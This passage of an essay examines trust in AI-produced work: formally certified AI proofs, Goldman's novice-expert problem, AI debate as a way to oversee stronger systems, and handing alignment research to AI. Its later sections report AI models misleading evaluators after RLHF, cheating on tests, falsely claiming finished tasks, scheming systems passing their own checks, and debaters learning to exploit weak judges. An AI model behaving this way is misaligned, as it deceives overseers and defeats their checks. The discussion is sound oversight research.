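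The uncertified October manuscripts are closer to Simon's later results, though they do include written arguments that experts can examine. With a certificate, nobody has to accept a theorem on Simon's word. But Hardwig thought that a chain of people taking one another's word must end with someone who has examined the evidence, and for many steps of a long certificate, the chain ends with the kernel rather than a person.

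### What mathematicians want from a proof

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that people were unhappy with Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand it, and that the argument had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought proving theorems was only part of the aim of mathematics, which was to advance human understanding.

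His evidence included his own early career. He had quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians left the field instead of building on his results, partly because they thought he would soon leave little in it to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort explaining his way of thinking, and the subject grew.

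The Yang–Mills result of late 2026 is the clearest example so far of a proof that was checked without being fully understood. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory makes mathematical sense, which is the first half of a famous problem. Five outside physicists checked whether the formal statement in the Lean code matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. They released about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" that proof.

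The physicists seem justified in believing the result if they read the statement carefully. They don't have to trust the model or the company, whereas Ines had to trust her doctor and the researchers behind him. But they may be unable to say why the theorem is true, which matters in practice. Suppose someone who has only a certificate for the four-colour theorem wants to know about maps drawn on a doughnut, which can need as many as seven colours. Someone who understood the proof could look for the steps that fail on a doughnut, but the person with only the certificate has to go back to the prover with a new question.

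Mathematicians disagree about how much of this understanding they will lose. Akshay Venkatesh, who also has a Fields Medal, told Quanta Magazine that they could lose their direct experience of it because of AI. He said that any piece of mathematics can be formulated in infinitely many ways, and that human values govern the choice. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, was more optimistic in the same article. He called AI without validation too unreliable for serious use, but thought mathematicians could now formalise a significant fraction of their subject with AI's help.

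In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) urges mathematicians to learn the new tools and respond to the disruption they will cause. He directs an institute that promotes those tools, and says this may make him complicit. In August, he added in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that the people he talks to worry less about losing their jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. Others had published their concerns in June in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. In its August announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signers and hope that mathematicians would "bring the ideas behind them to life".

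An AI proof can add to human understanding if someone has the time and background to study it, and this has already happened at least once. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. By August, it could list five papers in which mathematicians had developed the work further. But when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, the number of people with the time and background to study them did not increase.

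### Collaborator, client or reader

Some mathematicians clearly work with AI systems on proofs. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, spent about twelve hours with ChatGPT on a simplified version of a forty-year-old problem about optimisation. It kept giving him wrong proofs, and he put the parts that were right into the next prompt. After a few more days he had proved the full result. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues got a proof of a simple case from Google's models, saw in it how the general case might be proved, and sketched that proof for the models to complete. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he didn't know whose idea it was. In both cases the mathematicians could follow each line and used what they understood to guide the next step.

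Most of the October results seem to have come about differently. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Whoever wrote that prompt resembles a client more than a collaborator. A client decides what she wants, and a certificate helps her tell whether she got it, but her reasons don't affect how the work is done.

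Choosing the statement can still be a large contribution. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's thought experiment about an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions. People would ask it a thousand questions, and someone would have to think of concepts worth asking about. But mathematicians already credit this kind of contribution by naming a conjecture after the person who posed it, without listing that person as an author when somebody else proves it. Erdős is rightly famous for the hundreds of problems he posed, though he didn't collaborate with everyone who solved one. Someone who copies an Erdős problem into a prompt has contributed less than he did.

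It isn't certain that people chose all the October statements either. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated the problems itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. An independent advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the October proofs. Without the other prompts, outsiders can't tell whether people chose the problems or were just the first to read the proofs.

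A reader can become a collaborator later, if she understands enough of a proof to ask for a better one or to prove something the model didn't. Some people would still rather do the work themselves. In 2025 the mathematician van Doorn thought he was still better at mathematics than an AI, but didn't know how long that would last. He told Quanta Magazine that he had some projects to finish and wanted them to be his own, so he decided not to wait.

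## A non-expert judging between expert advisers

Anyone who has a certificate for a theorem can ignore who found the proof, but few practical questions come with certificates. People who can't judge an answer therefore have to judge the experts who give it, and sometimes the experts disagree. Suppose Hugo's house stands on clay, and he knows nothing about clay. He finds a crack in a wall and hires two surveyors. Reid thinks the foundations are sinking and recommends underpinning them with new concrete, which would cost £40,000. Shaw thinks the clay has shrunk in a dry summer and that the crack will close over the winter.

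Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone in this position can have good reasons to believe one expert over the other while remaining a novice. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman agrees that Hugo lacks the surveyors' reasons for their conclusions, but thinks he may have his own reasons to believe that one surveyor's reasons are better.

Hugo could also believe neither surveyor. Michael Huemer, whose view Worsnip summarises, recommends suspending judgement when experts disagree widely, because a layperson is even less likely than they are to find the answer. But a disagreement between two surveyors doesn't show that the profession is divided. Hugo also has to do something about the wall, and even waiting amounts to taking Shaw's advice.

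### Five sources of evidence

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

Some of the surveyors' claims are exoteric, meaning Hugo can check them himself, such as Reid's that a large oak stands three metres from the wall. Most are esoteric, such as a claim about how much this type of clay shrinks, and Hugo can't tell whether these are true or how strongly they support a conclusion. He can still notice that Reid has an answer to everything Shaw says, while Shaw has none to Reid's main points. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign that Reid knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them without learning anything about foundations.

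Hugo could ask ten more surveyors, but their agreement helps only if they would have noticed a mistake the first one made. Ten former pupils of Reid's might all repeat the same mistake. Qualifications and references are also judgments by other experts, so they have much the same weakness.

An adviser's interests are often easier to find out about. Reid, for example, may own a firm that does underpinning. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

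Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hugo may be able to check whether a surveyor was right in the past without being an expert, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, Hugo can't predict whether a crack will close over the winter, but he can ask Shaw's earlier clients whether theirs did.

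### Advisers that learned from the same text

Suppose Hugo describes the crack to two AI systems instead, and they disagree in the same way. Companies train their systems on much of the same text, so the systems may share errors as Reid's pupils do. Goldman shows with a short calculation why agreement among several advisers is weaker evidence when they share errors.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an AI system asserts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Once the system has asserted it, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second system agrees, Hugo should multiply the odds by the probability of its agreeing when the first is right, divided by the probability of its agreeing when the first is wrong. The result depends on how independent the two systems are:

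| Relation between the systems | Second agrees when first is right | Second agrees when first is wrong | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| **Partly shared errors** | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| **Fully shared errors** | 90% | 90% | 80% |

In the last row, the second system adds nothing, even though it sometimes disagrees with the first, because it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that such agreement adds no weight, and argues that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Worsnip reports that Jennifer Lackey doubts the principle applies to many real experts, who check one another's work at least a little and so have some independence. Systems from different companies probably belong in the middle row. Two copies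 of one model are closer to the last row, and asking the same model ten times mostly shows how stable its answer is.

Appraisals lose value for the same reason if they come from another AI system trained on similar text. The owners' interests still matter when the systems have different owners, for example if one system came from a building firm. Track records are the most useful evidence. In an afternoon, a tester could give both systems five hundred old cases with known outcomes, which nobody could ask of a surveyor. The test would need cases whose outcomes were not in the training data, and a new version of a system would need a new test.

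If Hugo's two advisers are copies of one model, however, they have the same record, owner and appraisals, so he can judge between them only by their arguments.

### Whether novices can use such evidence at all

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that people do choose experts by criteria like Goldman's and often gain knowledge that way. But Goldman wanted the criteria to show why one novice trusts well and another badly, and Levy argues that they can't, because applying them that carefully would take expertise that novices lack.

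Climate change is his main example. Sceptics with good training in debate can seem to win an argument with a better scientist. They accept that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer this, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another, which varies even between branches of a discipline. The sceptics have had allies with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They also point out that climate scientists depend on grants.

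Levy finds track records less helpful than they seem. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether she needed them. Hugo would have the same trouble if he asked Reid's former clients about his work. If Reid underpinned their houses and the cracks stopped growing, they don't know whether the cracks would have stopped anyway.

Philosophers call an expert's judgement on a question outside her own field epistemic trespassing, and regard the results as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts is in at least as bad a position. In his view, the criteria for choosing between experts only let people extend trust they already have. When both check credentials, someone who trusts the main scientific academies will trust the people they endorse, and someone who trusts a sceptical broadcaster will trust its guests.

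Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer have charged Levy with a radical scepticism on which novices can't learn from experts. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy calls this a misreading. He accepts that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be justified in holding it, and denies only that the criteria provide that justification.

A better reply may be that Levy has chosen the hardest cases. He concedes that disputes tend not to last when the track records are easy to read, because people have already used them to decide whom to believe. If so, the criteria settle many questions that nobody remembers as disputes. Hugo's surveyors probably don't have an industry helping them obscure the evidence. If he learns that Reid's firm sells underpinning, he has a reason to get another opinion, even if he knows nothing about clay. Levy still seems right that Hugo has to start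 by trusting somebody, such as the clients who tell him what happened to their walls.

Levy proposes changing the environment so that the signs people use to judge experts match reliability more closely, much as merchants developed trade associations when buyers could no longer know every seller. AI debate is an attempt to do this for a single question.

### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a less capable judge, usually a person, decides which is right. Developers could reward the systems for winning, in the hope that honesty would become the best way to win. The proposal relies on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute.

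An idealised example shows how a judge might settle a dispute he can't follow. Suppose one system gives Hugo a 1,024-step argument that his house needs underpinning. Each step depends on earlier ones, and step 700 is false. The other system has identified the false step. It requests the first system's conclusion as of step 512 and accepts it, so the flaw must come later. It then requests the conclusion as of step 768 and rejects it, which leaves steps 513 to 768. Each exchange halves the number of steps in dispute, and after ten exchanges only step 700 is left. Hugo inspects that step, finds it false, and rejects the argument. If he had instead checked ten steps at random, he would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

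The halving is useful when nobody has written out all 1,024 steps, because the first system must commit to a claim about the midpoint before it knows which half its opponent will attack. If the steps were all on paper, the opponent could just point to number 700. The procedure also protects sound arguments, because an opponent who disputes one can force ten halvings but will end up asking Hugo to reject a true step. Twenty halvings would be enough for an argument of over a million steps.

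*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original proposal's formal result, which is that if both sides play optimally, debate can answer any question in a class called PSPACE with a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The judge could therefore settle questions he could never work through himself, but real debaters don't play optimally.

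The example works only if Hugo can assess the last step. If that step is a claim that the crack was two millimetres wider in September than in June, and he has dated photographs with a ruler in them, he can. If it is a claim about how much a certain clay shrinks, he again faces an esoteric statement, and the debate has narrowed his problem without making it easier.

Debate also needs an honest opponent who can find the flaw. An opponent that picks the half of the argument that contains the flaw 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of picking correctly ten times in a row, and one that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Two copies of the same model may be especially bad at this if they share blind spots, as the agents that wrote and reviewed Bun's code may have. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so tangled that neither side can say where it goes wrong, which researchers call an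 obfuscated argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce this problem.

Finally, the argument has to divide into steps that are either true or false. Surveyors often weigh many inconclusive signs, and their mistake may be giving one slightly too much weight. Small doubts also add up. If each of 1,024 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 36%. Hugo could inspect any single step and correctly find it almost certain, even though the conclusion was probably unsupported. A program that checks formal certificates avoids these difficulties by checking every step, but nobody can write a house survey as a formal proof.

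### What happened when people judged debates

In early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. Short debates of this kind did not help judges in 2022. Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people debated hard questions about a story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, the baseline, where a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. When the people arguing were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

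Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Choosing more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which gives some support to the idea that truth has an advantage when both sides argue well.

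These judges had help that Hugo might not have. The experimenters marked quotations that really came from the story, so a judge knew at least those words were genuine. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate does not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.

Judges' existing beliefs are also an obstacle in debates about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who already had beliefs about the subject. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

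*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test with human judges. The researchers recruited 507 people online and assigned them to several versions of debate or to consultancy. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One asked whether an accident involving a supersonic aircraft in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers, each speaking three times in at most 100 words.

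Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate therefore helped, but 57.6% is modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Judges seemed to apply what they learned to related questions, which 58.4% answered correctly, though this was not significantly better than guessing.

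Combining judges' votes worked better. When groups voted, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve individual judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss their verdicts, which bears on the question of shared training. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched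 more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help panels of copies. The mixed panels also differed in other ways, such as the personas their members received, but the result fits Goldman's point that agreement is worth more when it comes from judges who would make different mistakes.

No experiment shows how well debate will work once the gap between debaters and judge is much larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. At the same gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but all of them did worse as the stronger system improved.

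### When the better argument is the false one

Goldman warned that a skilled debater can sound better informed than he is. Training can accidentally make AI models do the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on human approval, a standard method that rewards answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but the training also rewarded wrong answers when evaluators missed the errors.

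AI systems can also be more persuasive than people who stand to earn money by persuading. They could presumably move people towards false beliefs as well as true ones.

Neither finding refutes debate, in which somebody argues the other side. Evaluators in Wen's experiment were in something more like a consultancy, where an adviser who is wrong but argues well is dangerous. In a debate the honest side has the same skill, and the results of Michael and Khan suggest that this is usually enough when judges can verify quotations. It may not be enough when they can't. In the panels of identical models, the false view won more often even though each side had the same abilities. Training adds a risk, because a system that practises against a judge for long enough may learn that judge's weaknesses. In one 2026 study that Carro and colleagues cite, training through debate made a weak judge more accurate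 on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Judges may make this worse by looking for the wrong signs. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility* argues that laypeople who treat displays of intellectual virtue as evidence of credibility will misplace their trust. A debater that gracefully admits a small error may persuade a judge to accept a large one. Whether a debater answers objections is a better sign. Levy, in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, discusses Hrishikesh Joshi's argument that people lose their justification for believing experts unless they see the experts address even poor objections. A debate lets the judge see those answers. But an AI opponent can easily produce an objection to anything, so a judge learns little from how many objections it raises or how confidently it raises them.

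### Judging the step and deferring on the rest

In the halving example, Hugo judges step 700 by looking at the evidence for it, and the argument would have survived if he had found the step true. He has more influence than the manager who approved thirty drafts that would have been the same without her. *The Oversight Game* describes the human in a debate as a passive judge, which seems right about the arguing but understates the effect of the verdict.

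However, Hugo judges only a very small part of the argument. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in debate a person assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. If step 700 had been true and Hugo had accepted the whole argument, his evidence for the other 1,023 steps would have been that a capable opponent was looking for a flaw and chose to attack step 700. He would believe that his house needed underpinning because he thought the procedure would have exposed a mistake. On whether it would have, he defers to the people who designed and tested the procedure.

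Such deference can be reasonable because a procedure has a track record. Hugo doesn't need to understand clay to learn how often people like him, using it, reached the right answer on questions with known answers. If the figure were 95%, he would have good reason to follow the result. At 58%, a debate should move him only slightly, and certainly not enough to justify spending £40,000. He may still defer too much if he assumes that the debaters must know best, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

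Some evidence suggests that judges do more than register who won a debate. In the debates that Carro and colleagues studied, people in the groups that judged alone or went on to discuss the debate gave correct verdicts 61.3% of the time. Among the 27.6% of verdicts that people felt surest about, 75% were correct, so their confidence was some guide to whether a particular verdict was right. This suggests letting judges say they don't know and sending those cases to somebody else. The experiment didn't give judges that option, because everyone had to choose between two statements.

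Whoever writes the question also makes part of the decision. If the debate is about whether to underpin the house, neither debater gains by mentioning that Hugo could cut down the oak, or that he plans to sell next year and might prefer to lower the price. He can raise these points only if the procedure lets him speak. If he hires Reid and the advice is careless, he can sue Reid. But if he relies on a debate, he can judge the last step correctly and still have to pay for the wall because the opponent missed a flaw elsewhere.

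## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Hugo could reasonably rely on a debate about his wall if somebody had tested the procedure on cases with known answers. Testing AI systems this way is part of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. AI companies are starting to give this work to AI systems as well. People then can't check the work meant to show them which systems they can rely on.

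A company that wants to rely on a system's alignment research needs evidence that the research is sound. Some of that evidence comes from the same system, or from a copy or earlier version of it. That evidence supports the conclusion only if those systems are reliable, which is what the company wanted to find out. In the charm experiment, Emma took David's word and David took Carla's, but the chain ended with Anna, who had tested the detectors herself. When AI systems supply the evidence about their own research, the chain may be circular, as if Anna had taken Emma's word instead of testing the detectors.

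Circular evidence can still be useful, depending on how likely an unreliable system would be to produce the same report. Suppose a company thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being reliable and has it test itself. A reliable system would report a pass 95% of the time. If an unreliable one would do so 60% of the time, because careless work sometimes contains visible errors, a pass raises the probability that the system is reliable to 61%. If an unreliable one would also report a pass 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. This is the expected result if an unreliable system would be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

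### What full deference would involve

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses how to hand over the work despite this problem. It defines deference as having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing other serious risks, and making strategic decisions. In full deference, people trust the systems with everything and could not contain them if they turned out to be seriously misaligned. Deference can also be partial, as when a company lets AI systems do research that is hard to check but people still choose the strategy.

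Redwood Research sets two conditions for handing alignment research to AI systems safely and successfully. The systems must not be scheming, and they must be aligned and effective enough at the key tasks, which include aligning the next generation of systems and buying time for more safety work. A system that was honest but mediocre at research would meet only the first condition. As a rough target, Redwood suggests systems that have the judgement of top human experts and would do the work as acceptably as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. Its proposal mostly assumes that scheming has been dealt with separately, though Redwood considers scheming a large part of the difficulty.

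The proposal is mainly for developers who have to act in a hurry, for instance because a rival is close behind. According to the proposal, deferring in a rush is hugely risky, and having more time would be much better. A developer should hand over only when its best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives. If the alternatives are getting worse, that point may come while handing over is still extremely dangerous.

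### Why defer to a weaker system

Redwood Research recommends deferring to an AI system only slightly above the minimum capability that alignment research requires, rather than waiting for the most capable system available. It expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee on any given task. If a weaker system were misaligned, it would have a harder time seizing power, so people would have a better chance of recovering. It would also do less damage if somebody stole it.

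The weaker system would be slower, but this may matter less than it seems. Suppose the research would take people five years. A system that works 20 times as fast would take three months, and one that works 500 times as fast would take less than four days. The faster system would save nearly three months, but people would need at least a few months to prepare for a safe handover, and could well need longer for a more capable system. The weaker system could also study at length whether to hand over to a stronger one.

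This advice also guards against developers using safety research as an excuse to keep building more powerful systems. A developer can always say that a more powerful system will be better at the research, and keep putting off the question of when to rely on one. Redwood Research worries that handing research over to AI systems sounds more frightening than building a more powerful system, even when building is the riskier choice.

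The plan would be in trouble if even the minimum capability needed for the research were dangerous. The research might require a system that learns from a few examples as well as the best human experts do. Such a system could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might soon surpass people at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses that the work doesn't require such learning but isn't confident.

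### Each generation vouching for the next

The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect if they were aligned and wise enough to build successors that were wiser and more aligned, so that faults shrank with each generation. Redwood Research calls this hope a "Basin of Good Deference".

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain, drawing on earlier plans by Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith. The first system provides evidence that the second isn't scheming, the second provides evidence about the third, and so on. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only about a 60% chance that ten in a row were right.

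Those odds would improve if each generation were better at the job than the last. That could well happen with faults a system can detect, but it is less likely if the fault is in the standard the system judges by. A system that gives slightly too much credit to confident writing will tend to approve a successor that writes confidently, and it will not detect the fault.

Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how hard it would be to reach. One of its authors guesses that the chance of success after a good start is perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. Most of the difficulty is in getting the good start.

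### Research that people can still judge

Automating alignment research doesn't require giving up all supervision of it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes an "alignment MVP" from a "hand-off". An alignment MVP, or minimum viable product, is AI labour that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A hand-off happens when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Companies could have an alignment MVP without a hand-off if people monitored the research as it came out and stepped in when they saw a problem.

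Carlsmith thinks building an MVP is a better goal than trying to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, with human labour alone. Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align the less capable MVP, and might then align the superintelligence much faster with its help.

People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow an AI system's paper may still know how well that system did on problems that people could check. This track record helps only if the system performs similarly on problems they can't check.

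Some kinds of alignment research are harder to judge than others. When research aims to improve a number, such as a test score, anyone can see whether it succeeded. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new, and he thinks people have a good record of judging this work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual research.

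This plan would make the reasoning less circular, because an experiment can show that the system that designed it was wrong. But somebody still has to make a conceptual judgement about whether success on questions with checkable answers is good evidence about questions without them.

### Outsourcing work one could not do oneself

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) is more pessimistic. He compares the plan to a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, in green and transparent ink. The clients know too little to see what is wrong with the request. He thinks this usually happens when people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. They may misunderstand the expert or believe a bad one, and they won't fix the mistake because they won't notice it.

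Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this would prove too much. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, couldn't have designed an iPhone himself, yet the company made phones that worked. Paulson argued that it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it. Another commenter pointed out that anyone could see the Apollo astronauts return from the Moon without understanding the rocket. A formal certificate for a theorem is an even clearer example of work that is easier to check than to produce.

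johnswentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons, for instance because the boss could have done the work, or because the product is standard enough for other experts to catch mistakes. His uncle, who is in the septic business, paid someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. The uncle could tell that the result was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell beforehand which programmers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep hiring new ones until he found one.

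Paulson's reply works best when failure is easy to see. It is obvious when a rocket doesn't come back, but a scheming AI system may behave well in every test because it is scheming. The commenter who gave the Apollo example agreed that nobody yet had a reliable way to verify alignment. But some parts of alignment research are easier to verify, and the checking argument supports giving those parts to AI systems.

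Steven Byrnes objected that if people can't recognise a good solution, they will fail at alignment without AI too. johnswentworth replied that people who want to outsource the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, so they never learn what a solution would look like. Holden Karnofsky, who is more optimistic about automation, said this wasn't true of him. He wanted people to do alignment research now, partly so they would be better able to automate it later. Both sides expect the handover to go better if the people in charge of it have worked on the problem themselves.

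### Honest mistakes that nobody recognises

Even an honest system could produce research that misleads everyone. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong when the systems doing alignment research aren't scheming. The research is supposed to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. A reassuring but wrong assessment would be worse than finding no way to align that system, because the researchers would think they had succeeded.

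Their main concern is work that has no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one. Training on human approval can reward mistakes that people miss, as it did in Wen's experiment. Systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model, and a reviewer checking the statistics might never look at the file name.

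Correct results can also mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. An AI system then produces ten reassuring papers, each twice as likely to be reassuring if the new system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten use the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 2%, more than eighty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly lower that figure.

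Human scientists also make shared mistakes. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until better experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on errors being corrected in time, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They also doubt that debate in its present form could combine so much related evidence, even though one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent the method.

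Bowkis and colleagues haven't shown that future systems will make more undetected mistakes than people would. For current models, they cite developers' own figures on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. To study the harder cases, they suggest having AI systems continue research projects whose results came out after the systems were trained. This would avoid the circularity because the answers would come from people, but it would only work for problems that people had already solved.

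### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Part of the handover has already begun. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is partly circular.

The most detailed evidence on alignment research itself comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a report from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.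 It would then train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method had closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to improve results on several public tests, and if any of them showed no improvement, the overall score was zero.

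For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly still worked when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the responses. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The side effects are less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a loss of about 11 points. The chosen methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the report, that the check rules out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

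The agents also beat the human researchers in the study, though the two groups worked under unequal conditions. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, covering seven of the ten problems between them. The best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. A chart from Anthropic shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%. The human figure is an average for six people, and the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic says this isn't a direct comparison.

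Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. But all the agents had read published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas were useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

Much of the checking depended on models related to the one that did the research. Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' code and looked for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the Petri audits. The reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but this count excludes any cheating they didn't recognise. Other parts of the experiment provided independent evidence. The tests were public, some had fixed scoring rules, and the agents couldn't open the hidden test data. The code is also public, so outsiders can repeat the work.

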